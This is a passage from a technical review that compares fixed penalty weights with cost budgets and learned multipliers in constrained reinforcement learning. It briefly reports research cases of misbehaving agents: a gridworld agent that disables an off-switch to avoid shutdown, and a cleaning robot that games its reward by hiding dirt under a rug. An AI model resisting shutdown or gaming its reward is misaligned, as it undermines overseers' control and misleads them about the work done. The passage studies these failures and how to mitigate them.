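The slope of the frontier can't easily explain HalfCheetah's collapse either. If torque is measured as a fraction of its maximum, a coefficient of 0.1 subtracts at most 0.1 points per step, or 100 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. The unpenalized robot earned nearly 3,000, so a perfect optimizer would have kept the robot running. Perhaps the robot got stuck early in training, as Tessler and colleagues warn can happen, or the software shrank the reward by normalizing it before subtracting the penalty.

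Raising the coefficient a thousandfold hardly changed the results on Ant, but this may not mean that a wide range of weights works. A larger penalty may have had nothing left to suppress. The Ant task gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still for the whole episode can score about 1,000. Ant's torque of 17% is also close to the 14% at which HalfCheetah made no progress.

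Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested more finely spaced coefficients, from 0.00001 to 100 in tenfold steps, on five of these robots, leaving out Humanoid. The torque limit was 40%. Coefficients of 0.00001 and 0.0001 gave returns of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, while 0.1 gave about 200 on Swimmer. They concluded that no coefficient was good for every robot. Coefficients of 1 or more usually reduced violations but also reduced returns.

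Hu, Pei and colleagues' training method makes their result harder to interpret. It combines an ordinary learning agent with an evolving population of policies, which in these runs were selected only for reward. The agent learned partly from the experience of policies that ignored the torque limit. With large penalty coefficients on HalfCheetah, violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the return increased. A growing return can outweigh a fixed penalty, but they attribute the rise to the population, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

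### Six games at three levels of difficulty

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six games built on the engine of the shooter *Doom*. Agents learn from the images on the screen. In *Remedy Rush*, for example, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. In *Detonator's Dilemma*, it blows up barrels without hurting itself or passers-by.

One of their training methods uses a fixed penalty weight, and they tried four values on the easiest level of every game. The table shows the resulting costs, with those within budget in bold. The budgets are estimates based on the costs at which budget-tracking methods settled.

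| Game | Budget | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Armament Burden* | 50 | **9.09** | **1.64** | **0.10** | **0.04** |
| *Volcanic Venture* | 50 | 92.23 | **19.13** | **6.00** | **2.12** |
| *Precipice Plunge* | 50 | 408.35 | 399.14 | **2.29** | **1.20** |
| *Remedy Rush* | 5 | 50.49 | 23.06 | 6.03 | **0.03** |
| *Detonator's Dilemma* | 5 | 13.25 | 10.28 | 6.37 | **0.20** |
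| *Collateral Damage* | 5 | 41.34 | 33.23 | 24.60 | 8.55 |

The smallest weight that met the budget was 0.1 in *Armament Burden* and 2 in *Remedy Rush*, and none of the weights was large enough in *Collateral Damage*. The effect of raising the weight can also be abrupt. In *Precipice Plunge*, where the agent must descend a cave without hurting itself, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 barely reduced the damage, but raising it to 1 almost eliminated the damage.

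These comparisons mix differences in tasks with differences in units, since one game rewards the depth reached in a cave and another the number of barrels destroyed. The difficulty levels are a cleaner test because they change the surroundings but keep the same formulas for reward and cost. In a separate set of runs, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on all three levels with a penalty weight of 1.

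In *Detonator's Dilemma*, the higher levels have more barrels and faster creatures, and the cost rose from 8.45 to 15.56 and then 19.79. In *Precipice Plunge*, the cost was 0.69 on the first level, 61.19 on the second and 6.64 on the third, so the same weight kept the agent well within the budget on the first and third levels but not on the second. In *Collateral Damage*, the cost fell from 24.04 to 8.19 and then 1.35, and the return fell from 68.71 to 3.93.

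*Remedy Rush* shows how badly a penalty weight can transfer to a similar task. The second level has fewer health items, more poison and periods of darkness. The agent's return dropped from 28.21 to 0.01 and its cost from 6.75 to 0.03, because it had almost stopped collecting items.

A better outcome was possible on the harder level, where a method that adjusted the multiplier by feedback earned a reward of 32.92 at a cost of 5.15. With a penalty weight of 1, that method's policy would score about 28, while the policy the agent learned under that weight scores about zero. The weight therefore still favoured a useful policy, but it failed because it disrupted training. Even a designer who calculated the slope of the new frontier exactly could choose a weight that stops the agent from learning.

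A fixed weight can also do well without tuning. Tomilin and colleagues chose a weight of 1 arbitrarily, yet it gave the highest return of any method that stayed within the budget on the first level of *Precipice Plunge* and the second level of *Armament Burden*.

### A comparison without reward or cost units

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reported a sweep in which units can't explain the differences between tasks. Their agent is a neural network that adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier attempts, without any further training. At test time, the software multiplies the probability of each action by

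exp(−λĉ)

and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here ĉ is the predicted immediate cost of the action, divided by the standard deviation of cost in that environment. Changing the unit of cost therefore has no effect, and the reward doesn't appear in the formula.

The experiments tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks, each about three times the one before. The largest usable multiplier was the highest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. The best fixed multiplier was the usable value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return.

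| Environment | Largest usable multiplier | Best fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with a hidden goal) | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 10 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah (running with a hidden speed limit) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant (walking with a hidden speed limit) | 30 | 10 |

(In CarGoal, every multiplier clearly reduced the return, so the table gives the one that came closest to meeting the rule.)

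Both columns vary about thirtyfold, but the environments are more alike than that suggests. The values 10 and 30 are adjacent in the sweep, and a multiplier of 10 meets the 75% rule everywhere except in DarkRoom. DarkRoom has a small set of discrete moves, while the others use continuous controls. The best fixed value was 0.3 in three of the five environments.

The multiplier in this experiment, λ, weighs predicted cost against the probability the network gives an action, not against points. If the network gives a risky action e⁵ times the probability of a safe one, and their predicted costs differ by one standard deviation, λ must exceed 5 before the safe action becomes more likely. Some of the variation between environments may therefore come from how much more probability the trained network gives its usual actions.

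In the two navigation tasks, violations sometimes increased with the multiplier λ. Kwon and colleagues point out that the network predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't account for actions that are safe now but lead to danger later.

### Sweeps and transfer in SafeLife

SafeLife is a test of side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns or for reaching an exit. It can also destroy green patterns along the way, which affects its safety score but not its reward. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps over the side-effect penalty in three SafeLife tasks.

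In pattern removal, the exact penalty made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents stopped earning reward. Their side effects fell almost to zero only at slightly higher penalties, so no value gave a good compromise between performance and safety.

A nearly straight frontier would produce this abrupt switch but wouldn't explain why agents near the threshold did badly on both measures. Those agents fell short of the frontier, so training must have been part of the problem.

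Pattern creation was harder, and every agent in the sweep got a negative overall score, worse than doing nothing. The score is up to 100 points for reward and speed, minus 200 times the side effects, so a more lenient formula might have ranked some agents above inaction. But no penalty weight led to both a high reward and few side effects.

In navigation, Weights & Biases varied both the discount factor and the penalty. The discount factor had only a weak effect on the overall score, and the penalty had a much larger one. This suggests that the horizon, which can change λ* in principle, was less important here. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but changing the weight can't produce a policy that the agent is unable to learn, and no setting taught the agent to avoid the fragile green patterns by walking through yellow ones, which recover from damage.

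Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had more success reusing a weight across SafeLife tasks. They tuned their settings on one easy pattern-creation task and then used the same penalty schedule on three others. The table compares their agents with agents trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern creation (used for tuning) | 28% | higher |
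| Pattern creation with random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Pattern creation with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Easy pattern removal | about 75% | about the same |

The weight reduced side effects in all four tasks, and none of the agents gave up. But the reduction was much smaller in pattern removal than in the task used for tuning, so a designer who needed side effects below some fixed level would still have had to test each task. Changes to training also helped the weight transfer. Agents in one task trained for an extra million steps, and agents in another started on an easier version.

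The range of workable weights was not very wide even in the original task. When Turner and colleagues raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

### Penalties measured relative to the task

A designer could set the weight relative to something measured in each task instead of choosing a number of points. For the delivery robot, λ could be a quarter of the difference in return between the fastest and slowest routes. This gives a weight of 1 at the first site and 3 at the second, and the robot takes route B at both.

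The rule works because the second site differs mainly in how much the routes earn. But it responds only to returns, so it can't correct for a change in hazards. When the traffic thinned, the returns stayed the same, so the weight would have remained at 1 and the robot would still have moved to the market.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, scale the cost instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the return it could collect from that function after taking action a in state s. The method compares this with the return after doing nothing, written ∅:

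PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Suppose the auxiliary returns would total 100 if the agent did nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner changes them by 20 in total. The penalty is 20/100 of the weight λ, or 0.2λ. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 10 raises the two totals to 1,000 and 200, so the penalty is still 0.2λ. Dividing by the do-nothing total removes the arbitrary unit, as dividing by a standard deviation does, but it measures the change against what the agent could otherwise achieve.

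Dividing the penalty by SCALE also gives λ a reference point. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the agent receives exactly 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent will never finish the task, whatever the layout or the auxiliary rewards. The same weight, λ = 0.67, gave the best outcome in all five gridworlds for the version of the agent that plans several steps ahead.

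The reference point depends on the reward for the main task. If the goal earned 10 points, the agent would receive 10 − λ, and the threshold for λ would be 10. The scaling removes the units of the auxiliary rewards, but Turner and colleagues prove that λ must still grow in proportion to the main reward.

Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards also changes the balance. Suppose one of them averages 0.5 points per step and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Over an endless task, its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.996), or 125. Adding 1 point to every step raises the return to 375 without changing the difference between acting and doing nothing, so the penalty becomes a third as strong. Turner and colleagues avoid this in an alternative version that divides by the penalty of some mild action, since the constant cancels out of both penalties.

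Scaling didn't remove every difference between the five gridworlds. In one of them, the agent can disable an off-switch to avoid being shut down, and the desired behaviour is to leave it alone. A simpler version of the agent, which doesn't plan ahead, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At such a weight it would never reach the goal in the other gridworlds, so no single weight worked in all five for this version. Planning solved the problem by letting the agent account for the delayed effects of its actions, which no scaling of the immediate penalty could do.

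The later SafeLife experiments replaced SCALE with a simple average over the auxiliary functions, so the units of those functions mattered again. The weight of 0.1 in those experiments therefore can't be compared with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

Another option is to cap the reward for the main task but not the penalty, so that no gain can justify an arbitrarily large impact, as Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes. If the delivery robot's return were capped at 10, the routes at the second site would return 2, 9 and 10. At λ = 1 they would score 2, 8 and 7, and the robot would take B.

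But the cap has to suit the task. At a site where the routes earned 12, 15 and 18, all three would count as 10, and the robot would take the empty road. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a cap that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so the designer must know roughly what each task can earn.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the scaled penalty of attainable utility preservation but adjusts its weight λ while the agent operates instead of fixing it in advance. It uses conformal methods, which turn a record of past errors into a statistical guarantee, in this case on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer chooses an acceptable rate, and the procedure sets the weight for each task accordingly.

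## What a cost budget is invariant to

Supporters of cost budgets say that a budget, unlike a fixed penalty weight, doesn't depend on the reward scale. Tessler and colleagues make this claim for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), a method with a learned multiplier that they compared with fixed weights on six simulated robots. They call RCPO "reward agnostic", meaning "invariant to scaling of the underlying reward signal". They apply the same label to two earlier constrained algorithms, but not to training with a fixed penalty, which they call reward shaping.

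This invariance holds for the constrained problem, but not always for the algorithm that solves it. It also applies only to the reward. A budget still depends on how the designer counts cost, how long an episode lasts, whether later costs are discounted, and what the environment makes possible.

### Why the reward scale cancels

The proof has two steps. The first concerns the set of feasible policies, those with C ≤ d. As Wachi, Shen and Sui set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this set depends on the cost function, its discount factor, the limit and how the environment responds to actions. It doesn't depend on the reward, so changing the reward can't make a feasible policy infeasible or an infeasible one feasible.

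Second, multiply every reward by a positive constant ρ. For any two feasible policies π₁ and π₂,

ρJ(π₁) > ρJ(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂).

The ranking of the feasible policies stays the same, and so does the best one.

The first step holds for any change to the reward, not just rescaling. Adding a point per time step made the delivery robot prefer the slowest route, but with a budget of one collision, it could not have made a route with three collisions acceptable. A badly designed reward can ruin the robot's performance, but the best feasible policy still meets the limit.

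Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation is also harmless in principle, because the divisor is always positive. However, the software must compare the budget d with the raw cost. If it compares d with the cost divided by σ_c, the actual limit on the raw cost is dσ_c, which drifts as σ_c changes.

Multiplying rewards by ρ makes the return–cost frontier ρ times as steep, so the multiplier at the solution, λ*, also becomes ρ times as large. The algorithm has to find this new value, and its settings may work better for some multiplier sizes than for others.

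The proof also fails if the constraint is on reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents a method for training agents to withstand small disturbances to their observations. Its constraint requires the return under the worst disturbance to be at least d. If a programmer multiplies the rewards by 10 and leaves d alone, a policy can meet the constraint with a tenth of the worst-case performance previously required. One version of the method avoids this problem by setting d to the previous policy's worst-case return, which scales with the rewards.

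### The delivery robot under a budget

The table shows the robot with a budget of one collision per delivery, at three reward scales and at the second site. The last column shows the route the robot chooses with a fixed weight of 1 instead.

| Case | Return A | Return B | Return C | Best route under the budget | Matching multipliers | Route at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards × 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | **B** | 0.05 to 0.3 | A |
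| Original rewards | 6 | 9 | 10 | **B** | 0.5 to 3 | B |
| Rewards × 10 | 60 | 90 | 100 | **B** | 5 to 30 | C |
| Second site | 2 | 9 | 14 | **B** | 2.5 to 7 | C |

Randomizing doesn't help the robot. It could take A on two thirds of its deliveries and C on the rest, which also averages one collision, but its return would be 7.3 at the first site and 6 at the second, compared with 9 for B.

The proof covers the first three rows but not the fourth, because the returns at the second site are not a constant multiple of those at the first. The budget works there because each route causes as many collisions as before and B still earns more than A.

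Tessler and colleagues did not rescale any robot's rewards, so their experiments don't test the invariance directly. They did apply the same torque limit, 25% of the maximum, to six tasks, each with a different robot. RCPO ended at 15.2% for Ant and between 24% and 26.7% for the other five robots, three of which were slightly over the limit. A fixed coefficient of 0.1 produced torques from 13.6% to 32.8%.

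An algorithm can fall far short of the best return its limit allows, as RCPO did on Walker2d. Without any penalty, this robot had met the limit and earned a return of 3,364, so the limit should not have lowered its return. RCPO ended with 25.2% torque and a return of 592. The multiplier may have risen early in training, when the robot used more torque, and steered it towards a poor way of walking.

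### Rescaling the cost

If the designer multiplies every cost by κ, the constraint becomes κC ≤ d, or C ≤ d/κ. To keep the same feasible policies, the designer must also multiply d by κ. Suppose the robot's software starts logging each collision as a cost of 5 and the budget stays at 1. The robot may now have only one collision in five deliveries, so it takes the empty road on four deliveries out of five.

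Multiplying the cost and its limit by the same factor leaves the constrained problem mathematically unchanged, but it can affect training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. On its way to the ball, the hand had to stay inside a narrow cylinder, and each step outside added a cost. They used Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits each update to policies predicted to meet the budget.

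One experiment used violation costs of 0.01, 0.1 and 10 with limits of 0.25, 2.5 and 250, respectively. Each pair allows a discounted total of 25 violations, so the problem was the same in all three runs. The number of violations fell in much the same way in each run, but the hand took longer to learn the task when the cost was higher.

Jain and colleagues don't explain the delay. One possible cause is the separate network that the algorithm trains to predict future costs. In the run with the largest cost, that network had to learn values 1,000 times as large as in the run with the smallest, and the same training settings may not suit both.

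Dividing the cost by the budget avoids this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does so, which makes the limit 1 whatever the unit of cost. The three runs with the robot hand would then have had the same cost of 0.04 per violation. However, the effect of a penalty still depends on the reward scale. One of the paper's rewards subtracts half the normalized cost, up to a maximum of 1 point, which would hardly matter if success earned 100 points.

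### Episode length

When d limits the total cost of an episode, the permitted rate of harm depends on the episode's length. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe in a 1,000-step episode but only 1.25% in a 2,000-step episode.

Suppose the delivery robot works shifts of ten deliveries with a budget of ten collisions per shift. If the company extends the shift to 20 deliveries without changing the budget, the robot can average only half a collision per delivery. It then takes the empty road half the time, and its average return falls from 9 to 7.5, even though nobody decided to make it safer. If the company instead cut the shift to five deliveries, the robot could average two collisions per delivery and would take the market route half the time.

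A finer time step can have the same effect. Doubling a simulator's steps per second doubles the total cost of the same drive if the cost is added at every step spent near a hazard, but not if it is added once per collision.

Training software can also measure cost over fewer steps than a full episode. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies training in which thousands of simulators each run for a short stretch between updates. If the software compared the cost of a 50-step stretch with a budget meant for 1,000 steps, it would permit 20 times the intended cost per step. Waiting for episodes to finish doesn't solve this, because earlier versions of the policy caused part of each episode's cost.

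Lim and Yoo start different groups of simulators at different points in the episode, so that the short stretches together cover all of it. They add up the average cost of each stretch to estimate the cost of a whole episode. They require this estimate, plus a margin for sampling error and the influence of earlier policies, to be within the limit.

### Discounting the cost

Many algorithms discount costs as they discount rewards, so a collision after t steps counts as γ^t. If an agent causes harm at a constant rate p per step over T steps, its discounted cost is

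p(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

For an episode of 1,000 steps and a tolerated harm rate of 1%, the undiscounted budget is 10. With γ = 0.99, the fraction multiplying p is almost exactly 100, so the matching discounted budget is 1. Leaving the budget at 10 would permit harm on 10% of steps.

Even the converted budget doesn't limit the number of collisions, because discounting gives late ones little weight. An agent could stay safe for the first 459 steps and then collide on each of the remaining 541. Its discounted cost would be about 0.99, just within the budget of 1.

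*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the return but places the budget on the undiscounted cost. Wachi and colleagues point out that using one discount factor for both lets standard algorithms learn the value of the penalized reward, because it then equals the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost.

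RCPO trains the policy on a discounted penalty but adjusts the multiplier by comparing the original, undiscounted constraint with its limit. Its convergence proof assumes that the original constraint holds wherever training on the discounted penalty can converge. An agent that postpones its collisions would break this assumption.

A discounted constraint can also be stricter than the original. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) replaces the total cost of a short treatment with a discounted sum that continues indefinitely. If harm occurs at a constant rate, the discounted sum is larger when the treatment has fewer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The paper recommends short horizons and a discount factor close to 1, which keep the approximation conservative.

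### Impossible budgets

Suppose the company sends the robot to a third site, where every route is busy.

| Route | Return J | Expected collisions C | J − λC at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 3 | **6** |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Even the least harmful route causes two collisions, so no policy meets a budget of one. Mixing routes can't help, because the average is still at least two. Optimizing with a fixed weight of 1 still selects route B, with no sign that the budget can't be met.

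The cost exceeds the budget by at least 1 at every update, so a learned multiplier with a step size of 0.1 grows by at least 0.1 each time and reaches 100 or more after 1,000 updates. Once the multiplier passes 4, the robot prefers A, the least harmful route, but the multiplier keeps rising and can eventually damage training.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues deliberately reproduced this failure. They required a simulated game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million of 10 million training steps. The multiplier kept growing, the predictions of future reward and cost diverged, and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used a softmax to keep the weights between 0 and 1, although this doesn't make an impossible limit achievable.

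A rising multiplier can warn that no policy can meet the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to give each starting state its own multiplier. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the limit has no effect, finite where the agent is exactly at the limit, and grows without bound where no policy can meet it. In one of the paper's examples, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop and will inevitably collide if it starts any closer to an obstacle. A single budget averaged over all starting points would hide these cases.

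But a multiplier can also keep rising under a feasible budget. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for heating and cooling in simulated buildings in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* In two long runs with a limit on average discomfort, the multiplier climbed from 1 to 50 in one and 61 in the other, because discomfort fell below the limit only when the building was almost empty. Another controller, which used a model to correct each action, kept discomfort at less than half the limit on held-out buildings, so the limit was probably achievable and the first controller had not learned to meet it.

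Whether a budget can be met sometimes depends on whether the agent may refuse the task. If the robot at the third site could stay parked, with no reward and no collisions, it could meet the budget by taking route B on one delivery in three and skipping the rest. It would then average one collision per requested delivery, but most customers would get no parcel.

### Budgets that are too loose

A budget gives the agent no reason to reduce harm below the limit. When traffic at the first site fell by 60%, route B averaged 0.4 collisions and route C 1.2. Under a budget of one collision, the best policy takes C on three quarters of deliveries and B on the rest. This policy still averages exactly one collision, so the safer streets make deliveries faster without reducing collisions.

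If the market became so quiet that C caused 0.6 collisions, the budget would have no effect and λ* would be zero. If a new road then opened with no traffic and a return of 9.9, the robot would still choose C, which returns 10, and cause 0.6 collisions to gain 0.1 points. With any fixed weight above about 0.17, it would take the new road. A designer could add a small penalty to the budget. This penalty would depend on the reward scale, but only when collisions are below the limit.

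The building controllers let us compare a weight with a limit on new tasks. In a separate experiment, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues used a controller that predicts the next temperature in each room and picks the cheapest action every five minutes. One version considered only actions predicted to keep every room comfortable. This limit applies at every step, so it is stricter than a budget on expected cost. The other version penalized actions by a weight for each degree outside the comfortable range.

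The weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the limit there, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. It scored 11.6% worse in Phoenix, while there was no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A weight ten times as large matched the limit on both sets. It didn't make the controller too cautious because it applied only to violations, like the squared penalty that Wolf and colleagues used.

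The limit did worse when comfort wasn't worth the harm involved. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues recalculated the scores on the training scenarios with comfort counting for a hundredth as much, and the best penalty then beat the limit by 28%. A designer who knows how much reward offsets a given amount of harm can therefore do worse with a limit than with a penalty.

### A trained policy in a new environment

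In the heating experiment, the software reapplied the limit in every building. Many agents instead stop learning before deployment, and after that neither λ nor d affects what they do.

Suppose the robot has learned to take the yard route under a budget of one collision per delivery, and the company then copies its policy to a site where the yard is twice as busy. The robot now has two collisions per delivery, as would a robot trained with a fixed weight to take the same route. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected cost as a function of both the policy and the environment's dynamics, so a policy that is feasible in one environment may not be feasible in another.

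The driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues show the effect. Their best constrained model stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time on real scenes and 83.0% on harder synthetic ones. It avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time on real scenes and 85.3% on synthetic ones. With informed fixed weights and the same order of normalization, the synthetic-scene figures were 73.1% and 77.8%. The constrained model was still safer, but it fell further below its 99% targets than it had on real scenes.

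A budget can still control a deployed agent if the software keeps enforcing it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* computes a limit for each action from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context, and changes any proposed action that would exceed it. The method depends on predicting each action's cost correctly in the new environment.

### Indicator costs and target rates

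Much of the trouble with budgets comes from the unit of d. Roy and colleagues give it a more stable one by restricting costs to indicators, which are 1 when the agent shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. If Z is the sum of the discount factors over an episode, the expected discounted cost is Z times the probability of the behaviour at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Dividing both sides of the constraint by Z gives

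probability of the behaviour ≤ d/Z.

The designer can then set the right-hand side directly as a target rate between 0 and 1. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the indicator over recent steps with equal weights, so the calculation uses neither the discount factor nor the episode length. They contrast this with earlier work on simulated robots, in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs.

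They used target rates in two game worlds. In a small arena, the character had to reach a goal while spending at most 10% of its time looking away from a marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit, or low on energy. In a much larger world with buildings and mountains, they kept the rates for the marker, the ground and energy, tightened the lava rate to 0.1%, and removed the speed limit. The character met its constraints in both worlds.

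They also raised the discount factor from 0.9 in the arena to 0.99 in the larger world. For long episodes, this raises Z from about 10 to about 100, so discounted budgets would have had to be ten times as large to permit the same rates. The target rates needed no such correction, although the step size for the multipliers fell from 0.03 to 0.00005.

A rate computed from an indicator counts all harms equally unless the designer gives each kind of harm its own constraint. An agent can also lower the rate by waiting. If at most 1% of steps may contain a collision, a robot can hit someone and then stand still for 99 steps. A limit on the total number of collisions per episode would prevent this.

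When the target applies to whole attempts, as in the experiments by Girgis and colleagues, waiting doesn't help, but the length of the attempt matters again. If each step carries the same small risk, doubling the number of steps nearly doubles the chance of at least one violation, so the agent has to halve its risk per step to meet the same target.

### Fixed penalties described as constraints

A paper can describe its method in terms of constraints and still train with a fixed penalty weight. A fixed weight is a Lagrange multiplier that never changes, so an algorithm called "Lagrangian" may not enforce any limit.

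In an October 2026 example from *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a simulated robot has to clean four dirty squares on a 5 × 5 grid. It should carry the dirt to a bin, but a cheap sensor also gives it a point for hiding dirt under a rug. Trained on the sensor's reward alone, the robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

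The remedy assigns a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a further cost of 1 if it ends the episode still carrying some. The training reward subtracts this cost multiplied by 2, a fixed value that Osei discloses. Covering dirt therefore earns 1 point and loses 2. If a programmer tripled the sensor's reward, covering dirt would earn 3 points and lose 2, so the robot would again gain by doing it.

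With the penalty, the robot delivered two pieces of dirt and hid none. Its final run still had a cost of 1 because it picked up a third piece and never delivered it. Besides adding the penalty, Osei changed the training data so that half of each batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei also trained and tested the robot on only one layout, so the experiment can't show whether a weight of 2 would work on another.

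Osei proves that the number of squares the robot appears to clean equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that at most K of the apparently clean squares were false successes. That guarantee would hold at any reward scale, because the cost is measured in pieces of dirt, not points. However, Osei did not train a robot with the cap.

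## Reward scale in algorithms that learn the multiplier

With a budget of one collision per delivery, the best route is the same at any reward scale, but the training algorithm still has to find a multiplier that makes the robot take it. The right multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards. An algorithm that searches with fixed settings may take a very long time to reach a large multiplier and may repeatedly overshoot a small one.

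### The standard update

After each round of training, the usual algorithm compares the measured cost C with the budget d and sets

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is the step size. The multiplier can't drop below zero, because a negative one would reward harm.

The multiplier λ stops moving when the cost C equals the budget d, or when λ is zero and C is below d. Neither condition involves the reward, so training can end with the same policy at every reward scale. The path to that policy does depend on the scale, through η. The multiplier is in points per collision and C − d is in collisions, so η is in points per collision squared. If rewards grow 100-fold, η must also grow 100-fold for training to follow the same path.

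Suppose η is 0.035 and the cost stays 10 above the budget. Each update then adds 0.35 to λ, which takes nine updates to climb from 0 to a λ* of 3. With rewards 100 times as large, λ* is 300 and the climb takes about 860 updates, and the cost exceeds the budget throughout. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used this step size in runs of 10 million steps with one update every 20,000 steps, or 500 updates. At the larger reward scale, such a run would end with λ at 175, well short of 300.

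The table shows the delivery robot with a budget of one collision per delivery, a step size of 0.06 and λ starting at zero. It assumes the robot makes 100 deliveries between updates and always takes the best route for the current λ.

| Rewards | Multipliers that select B | Updates before the robot takes B | Collisions before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.03 | never | – |
| × 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 1 | 300 |
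| Original | 0.5 to 3 | 5 | 1,500 |
| × 10 | 5 to 30 | 42 | 12,600 |
| × 100 | 50 to 300 | 417 | 125,100 |

In the first row, the steps are too large. The first update takes λ from 0 to 0.12, far above the range in which the robot chooses route B. The robot switches to the empty road and has no collisions, so λ falls to 0.06 and then to 0, and the robot returns to the market. Over this cycle it averages one collision per delivery, which meets the budget. But its average return is 7.3 in the original points instead of 9, and training can only end on route A or route C.

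Rescaling the cost has an even larger effect. If the software logs each collision as 5 instead of 1 and the designer multiplies the budget by five to match, λ climbs five times as fast towards a target a fifth as large, so it arrives in a twenty-fifth of the time. To keep the same path, the designer must divide η by 25.

Some programs pass the excess cost to an optimizer instead of multiplying it by η. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* lets the designer choose the optimizer. With Adam, a common optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, a steady excess of any size raises λ by about η per update. At η = 0.035, λ takes about 86 updates to reach 3 and about 8,600 to reach 300, so the reward scale matters as much as before.

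These delays qualify the claim by Tessler and colleagues that their algorithm, RCPO, is "reward agnostic". Their convergence proof applies to training that never ends, with step sizes that shrink over time but add up to infinity, so that λ can eventually move any distance. A step size of 0.035/k at update k meets both step-size conditions. With a steady excess of 10, λ would pass 3 after about 3,000 updates, but it would need about 10³⁷² updates to pass 300.

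### Reacting to present, past and rising costs

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the earliest full account of this problem while addressing another, the tendency of learned multipliers to oscillate. It treats the multiplier, λ, as the control signal in a feedback system. The standard update is then integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated excess of cost over the budget. λ keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the budget, so it is highest just when it should stop pushing the cost down. The cost then falls too far, λ declines, and the cycle repeats.

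Their method adds the two other terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_prev)).

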